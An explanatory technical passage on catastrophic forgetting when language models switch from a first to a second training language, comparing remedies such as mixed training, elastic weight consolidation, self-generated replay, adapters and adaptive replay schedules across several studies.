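In the first hundred steps or so after a switch, the first language is probably only hidden. By the end of that period, the bilingual models had nearly stopped producing the dropped language, but they could still read it and relearned it almost at once. Freezing experiments by Han and colleagues suggest that after 40 million tokens, output damage is still a large part of the total, though the rest of the network has also changed.

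The L2 stage in Arnett and colleagues' experiment lasted 64,000 steps. Its learning rate began at about 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, close to the constant 6 × 10⁻⁵ of the bilingual experiment, and declined steadily, presumably to zero. If random drift follows the 1/η² rule in natural language as it does in the grammar, the stage would cause as much drift as about 17,000 steps of the bilingual experiment, where French had lost nearly all its advantage in relearning after 1,000 steps. This estimate ignores the larger size of Arnett and colleagues' models and the directed changes needed to learn L2, which would add to the damage. By the end of such a stage, the model has probably lost most of what was specific to L1, and what survives is largely what L2 also uses.

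Gogoulou and colleagues' loss figures fit this view, since little of the benefit of the English stage remained after much longer training on Icelandic. However, the researchers didn't test how quickly the models could relearn English. There is still no relearning curve for text models that learned one language and then only another. Arnett and colleagues have released every checkpoint of their models, so other researchers could measure one without training a bilingual model from scratch.

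## What keeps the first language during training on the second

Researchers have tried two ways to prevent the forgetting, each based on one of the causes described so far. One is to put some L1 text back into the batches, which should stop L1 loss from rising if it rises because there is no L1 text to correct harmful updates. The other is to hold in place the weights that L1 depends on, which should help if the loss rises because L2 training moves them.

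### Keeping L1 text in the second stage

Constantinescu and colleagues' models kept their English when the second stage of training still included it. They started from the same L1 checkpoints as the models that switched abruptly, so the first stage can't explain the difference.

Mixing L1 text into the second stage requires more computation. That stage contained as much L1 text as L2 text, so the models processed about twice as much text to cover the same amount of L2. Compared with an abrupt switch, GPT-2 learned L2 worse with the mixed text, while RoBERTa learned it better.

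### Penalising changes to important weights

A developer who no longer has the L1 text can try to protect the weights instead. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the L2 loss:

total loss = L2 loss + λ × sum over every weight *i* of F_i × (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i is the weight's current value, θ_i* is its value at the end of L1 training, and F_i measures how much L1 performance depends on that weight. A larger λ strengthens the whole penalty.

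The penalty comes from the curvature term, ½ d′Hd, which estimates how much a weight change d raises L1 loss. For a GPT-2 model with 137 million weights, H has about 19 quadrillion entries, far too many to store. EWC therefore replaces H with the Fisher information, which requires only gradients, and keeps only the diagonal, one number F_i per weight. To estimate F_i, Constantinescu and colleagues sampled next tokens from the L1-trained model, calculated the gradient of each token's log probability, and averaged the squared gradients.

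EWC can misjudge how much a weight change harms L1 because it keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose the L1 predictions depend only on the sum of two weights. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the predictions unchanged, yet EWC penalises both changes. Raising both by 0.1 does twice as much damage as EWC's penalty implies.

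In these experiments, EWC could preserve L1 (English) or let the model learn L2, but not both. With a large λ, English stayed at its former level and the model learned almost nothing of L2. Keeping English at the level of a monolingual model raised L2 loss by about 1.5 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the correct L2 token to less than a quarter of what it would otherwise be. With a small λ, the model learned L2 better but lost English, by amounts that varied more from run to run. The team chose the λ values at which performance in the two languages was about equal, 20 for GPT-2 and 150 for RoBERTa.

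With training extended to 48 passes per language, L2 still stopped improving at about the same point, so the EWC penalty limits how well the model learns L2 and doesn't just slow the learning. EWC seems to keep the model from reaching the weights that interleaved training finds, either because its diagonal approximation penalises harmless combinations of weight changes or because the curvature at the switch is a poor guide to the L1 loss further away.

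Constantinescu and colleagues trained models on one of ten other natural languages, or on the programming language Java, before switching to English. How closely the first language was related to English clearly affected English grammar scores only under EWC. A model that can't change its weights much probably has to learn English by reusing what it learned from the first language.

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, got a better result. They trained all of the about 2 billion weights in Google's Gemma2 model on a tenth of the Lithuanian text in a large web collection. They estimated F_i from MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions in English, and tried six values of λ from 0 to 10¹². Without the penalty, accuracy often fell below its starting level. With a suitable penalty, the model beat the unpenalised one on all seven English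 benchmarks and on five of the seven in Lithuanian. With the highest λ, the model hardly differed from the original Gemma2, which suggests it had learned very little.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Gemma2 wasn't learning a language from scratch, and each run trained it on Lithuanian for only about four hours. The run without the penalty also looks like a weak baseline, since even its Lithuanian accuracy suffered. All six runs used the same learning rate, so we can't tell whether a lower one would have worked as well as the penalty.

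### Replaying text that the model writes itself

Another option is to leave the weights free and protect the model's predictions. Marek and colleagues do this by adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on new text + λ × replay loss

The replay loss is computed on old text or a substitute for it. Anthony Robins introduced the idea of a substitute in 1995 with "pseudorehearsal". He gave a trained network random inputs, recorded its outputs, and mixed these pairs into its training on new items. The pairs were not from the network's original training, but they captured how it behaved, so training on them roughly preserved that behaviour.

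Language models suit this approach because they can write realistic text. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, LAMOL (2020), which prompted a model with special tokens to generate its own replay data. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before the new training, prompt it with only a single marker that identifies the old body of text, and sample each token according to the model's own probabilities.

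The replay loss can be either the ordinary next-token loss on this text or the KL divergence between the frozen copy's probabilities and the current model's. On text that the frozen copy wrote, the KL divergence equals the expected rise in the ordinary loss relative to the frozen copy's, so the two losses have the same gradient on average.

The ordinary loss is noisier, though. Suppose the frozen copy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the current model still does the same. The KL gradient is then zero. The ordinary loss uses the sampled token as the only correct answer, so if that is the first token, the gradients on the three scores are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. These gradients cancel out over many samples, but each batch still changes the weights.

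To test the methods, Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages and then on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With ordinary training, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot the web text. It forgot least with the KL penalty, which worked as well on text the model had written as on the real web pages. Using the ordinary loss on replayed text worked nearly as well.

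Text generated by the model contains nothing it didn't already know, so training on that text must protect the first language by correcting harmful updates as they happen, not by teaching the old material again. This is good evidence that the forgetting comes mostly from the lack of this correction, rather than from any real conflict between old and new text.

Replaying text from another source is riskier. Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model tuned to follow instructions, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They replayed either text generated by the model itself or the public training data of OLMo 3, a different model. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with both. The ordinary loss on the OLMo data made forgetting worse than no replay, possibly because Llama then had to learn a second new body of text, whereas the KL penalty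 only discourages changes in its predictions on that text.

Text sampled from the model may also cover rare knowledge poorly, since the model seldom mentions it. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* reports an experiment with biographies that compared narrow and broad replay. The model forgot noticeably more when the replay data had two biographies each for half the people and none for the rest than when a similar amount of replay covered more people.

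### When the network has no room left

Replay can only work if some set of weights predicts both languages well. Marek and colleagues tested this by training a small model on different mixtures of English and Spanish web text until it stopped improving. No mixture gave a low loss in both languages, so the model was too small to learn both as well as it could have learned either one alone.

Two models were trained further on Spanish with the KL penalty, and this limit explains why only the one that had been trained on 20 tokens per weight improved without losing English. The other had 6 million weights and had been trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per weight. Changing λ only improved one of its languages at the expense of the other.

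Estimates of how much a transformer can store range from 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, the 6-million-weight model can hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes, so it had probably filled up long before the end of its 100 billion training tokens. In further runs, Marek and colleagues trained every model on Spanish until it reached a fixed loss, or stopped after 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty, all the models reached the target loss but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models never reached it.

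Like the models of Arnett and colleagues, those of Gogoulou and colleagues probably still had room when the language changed. The smallest was trained on about 580 tokens of L1 per weight and the largest on 56. Both figures are far below 17,000, though 580 is well above the level at which Marek and colleagues found plenty of room. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run sometimes train a small one on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. For such a model, replay may preserve L1 only by blocking the learning of L2.

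### Slower training

The learning rate also affects forgetting. In another set of runs, Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-weight models on English until the loss reached 3.2 nats, and then on Spanish until all reached the same Spanish loss, varying the learning rate in both stages. A low rate during Spanish training reduced forgetting, and so did a high rate during English training. The second result fits the curvature argument, because high rates tend to lead models to flatter minima.

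Lowering the learning rate stops helping below a certain point, because halving it then only doubles the number of steps. A lower rate removes the extra damage that large steps do, but the gradient from the second language still carries no information about the first.

With replay, which mixes old text into the batches, the models could train on Spanish at a high learning rate and reach the target much sooner, without the forgetting that a high rate otherwise causes. For speed, Marek and colleagues put the English and Spanish sequences into one batch and used the ordinary loss for both. This is effectively a mixed second stage, so a schedule that includes L1 text can be faster than an abrupt switch at a very low learning rate.

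### Whether larger models forget less

Gogoulou and colleagues found about the same amount of forgetting in models with 126 million, 356 million and 1.3 billion weights, but Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less, with or without replay. The experiments controlled for different things.

| | Gogoulou and colleagues | Marek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 126 million to 1.3 billion weights | mostly up to 46 million |
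| Equal when the new training begins | amount of L1 text | loss on the old text |
| New training ends | after 35,000 steps | at a fixed loss on the new text |
| Replay | none | with and without |

In Gogoulou and colleagues' experiment, models of different sizes trained on the same amount of English, so the largest ended up best at it and had the most to lose. The largest model also learned more Icelandic by the end, with a loss of 2.26 against 2.58, which may have required larger changes. Marek and colleagues remove both differences by starting the models at equal loss and stopping each once it has learned as much as the others. The larger model reaches the starting loss with less text and has more capacity left.

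The learning rates complicate the comparison. Gogoulou and colleagues used a peak rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest model and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest. A lower rate should reduce forgetting, but the largest model's results showed no such benefit. Size may therefore help less over tens of billions of tokens than in the short runs of Marek and colleagues, but nobody has run the two designs on the same models. Even in the short runs, replay mattered much more than size.

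Forgetting also depends on the amount of new text. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) trained multilingual models to translate between English and a few of the languages they already knew, then tested translation directions left out of this training. Most models forgot little after training on 117,000 sentence pairs, but forgetting was severe with 54 million pairs. At that size, models built only for translation sometimes scored close to zero.

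The two collections differed in languages and quality, so Liu and Niehues also drew samples of different sizes from the larger one. At 12,000 sentences per language pair, the scores hardly changed. At 120,000, translation into languages missing from the training began to get worse, and at 1.2 million the forgetting was severe. Larger models forgot less when trained on the same amount of data. They conclude that the size of the model relative to the amount of new text largely determines how much it forgets.

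Some of that forgetting was a failure to choose the right language. After training on the smaller set, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 was asked for translations in combinations missing from that set, such as German to Czech. It answered in the right language only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent before. Every German example in training had been paired with English, so the model had learned to answer German with English. When Liu and Niehues wrote the training instructions in the target language instead, the figure was 82 per cent, and the translations were better than the original model's.

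### Adapters

LoRA, the most common kind of low-rank adapter, freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 12,288 in total. One might expect such a small change to do little harm to the first language.

Studies disagree on whether LoRA reduces forgetting. Liu and Niehues found about as much forgetting with LoRA as with full training, using adapters at rank 8 throughout the network. They cite a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues in which LoRA learned less and forgot less on code and mathematics, and one by Kalajdzievski in which it did not solve the problem. Liu and Niehues suggest that translation is a smaller change for these models than code or mathematics, which would leave less forgetting for LoRA to prevent. But in Marek and colleagues' mathematics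 experiment, LoRA learned less than full training and forgot more.

The learning rate may explain some of the conflict. Marek and colleagues used the same low rate of 10⁻⁵ for every method, whereas adapters usually train at a much higher one, so their LoRA run may have been a poor example of the method. The low rate would explain the weak learning better than the extra forgetting. It also matters which weights the adapter leaves unchanged, as Han and colleagues showed for the output weights in their TinyLlama runs. A low-rank change can still cause forgetting, because it can involve the few patterns that Hidekel and Raviv found to cause most of the damage.

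A separate adapter for each language protects the first language more reliably. The original weights never change, so removing the L2 adapter restores the old model exactly. *BLOOM+1* (Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) tested how well models learn this way by adding eight languages, including Russian, Korean and Guarani, to the multilingual model BLOOM, with at most 100,000 text samples for each. On tasks in the new languages, adapters gave better results than continued training of the whole model when the model had 3 billion weights or more, but worse results at 560 million.

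The comparison of adapters with full training did not cover what happened to the old languages. Full training also predicted Russian text better than the adapters did, even where it scored lower on tasks, so the ranking depends on the measure. A model with one adapter per language needs the language of its input identified, which is awkward for text that mixes languages. Using separate adapters also gives up any improvement that the second language might bring to the first.

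### Adding a language to a current model

Developers mostly rely on replay. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes it as widely used and often effective. Its examples include a Japanese model made by continuing to train Llama 2 on a mixture of Japanese and English. Developers have to decide how much first-language text to include, since every replayed token either takes the place of a new one or adds to the cost of training.

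Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, compared fixed shares of 10, 17 and 32 per cent when adding German text or legal text to recent models. More replay meant less forgetting and slower learning of the new material. They also tried letting the share vary during training, by giving every candidate passage a score:

score of a new passage = current loss − loss of a model trained only on the new text

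score of an old passage = current loss − loss of the original model

A German passage's score is the current model's loss on it minus the German specialist's loss, which shows how much the model still has to learn. An English passage's score is the rise in the model's loss on it, which shows how much the model has forgotten. At each step, the method draws twice as many passages as it needs and trains on those with the highest scores. Suppose the current model has a loss of 2.3 nats on a German passage and the German specialist has 1.9, while the model's loss on an English passage has risen from 1.50 to 1.75. The German passage scores 0.40 and the English one 0.25, so the German passage ranks higher. If the German score later falls to 0.10 and the English score stays the same, the English passage ranks higher.

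With the 9-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, the method reached a German loss of 1.790 and raised the loss on general text by 0.028 nats. A fixed replay share of 17 per cent gave 1.796 and 0.035. The difference is small, and the main benefit is that the developer needn't guess the share in advance. The gain was larger on legal text. With Nvidia's Nemotron, which has 12 billion weights, forgetting was 0.071 nats, compared with 0.125 under 10 per cent replay, for the same amount of learning.

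Replay on demand also protects different categories of knowledge more evenly than a fixed mixture does. Thede and colleagues compared how much Nemotron forgot in each category during German training, with and without replay. When old text was fixed at 17 per cent, a category that would have lost 0.10 nats more than another without replay still lost about 0.09 more. With replay on demand, the gap shrank to about 0.04, although the share of old text averaged only 24 per cent. *When to Review* (2026) is also critical of fixed mixtures, and schedules each old example separately using an algorithm developed for human memorisation.

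To calculate the scores, Thede and colleagues must first train a specialist model on the new text until it stops improving, then make an extra pass over the candidates at every step. A developer could instead use that computation to try several fixed shares. The models had also probably seen a good deal of German before, so the test was much easier than a switch from English alone to Icelandic would be.

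The training data of Qwen3.5 isn't public, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's data instead, with the ordinary loss. This reduced forgetting, although Marek and colleagues had found that the same combination could make it worse. Compared with no replay, benchmark scores fell 43 per cent less after German training for the 9-billion-weight model and 46 per cent less for the 4-billion-weight version. The advantage over fixed shares was smaller on these benchmarks than on the loss, which Thede and colleagues attributed to Nemotron's data being a poor match for what Qwen had learned.

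Second-stage text can protect L1 even when it contains no L1. Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion weights on instructions in eleven languages other than English. They had first trained some copies on Alpaca, a set of English instructions built from the same starting tasks as the multilingual ones. For other copies, they started from the companies' own instruction-tuned versions. The table gives average scores on five English tests, where higher is better.

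| Model | First-stage training | Before the multilingual stage | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 0.343 | 0.371 |
| Mistral 7B | company's own | 0.449 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 0.247 | 0.265 |
| Llama 3 8B | company's own | 0.372 | 0.178 |

Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the instructions in the two stages were. The companies' versions both fell below the level of the Alpaca models, and their higher starting point could explain only a fall to that level. For cases where the instructions don't match, the researchers tried replaying English answers that the first-stage model had generated, and freezing some of the model's layers. Both methods reduced the shift in its hidden activations.
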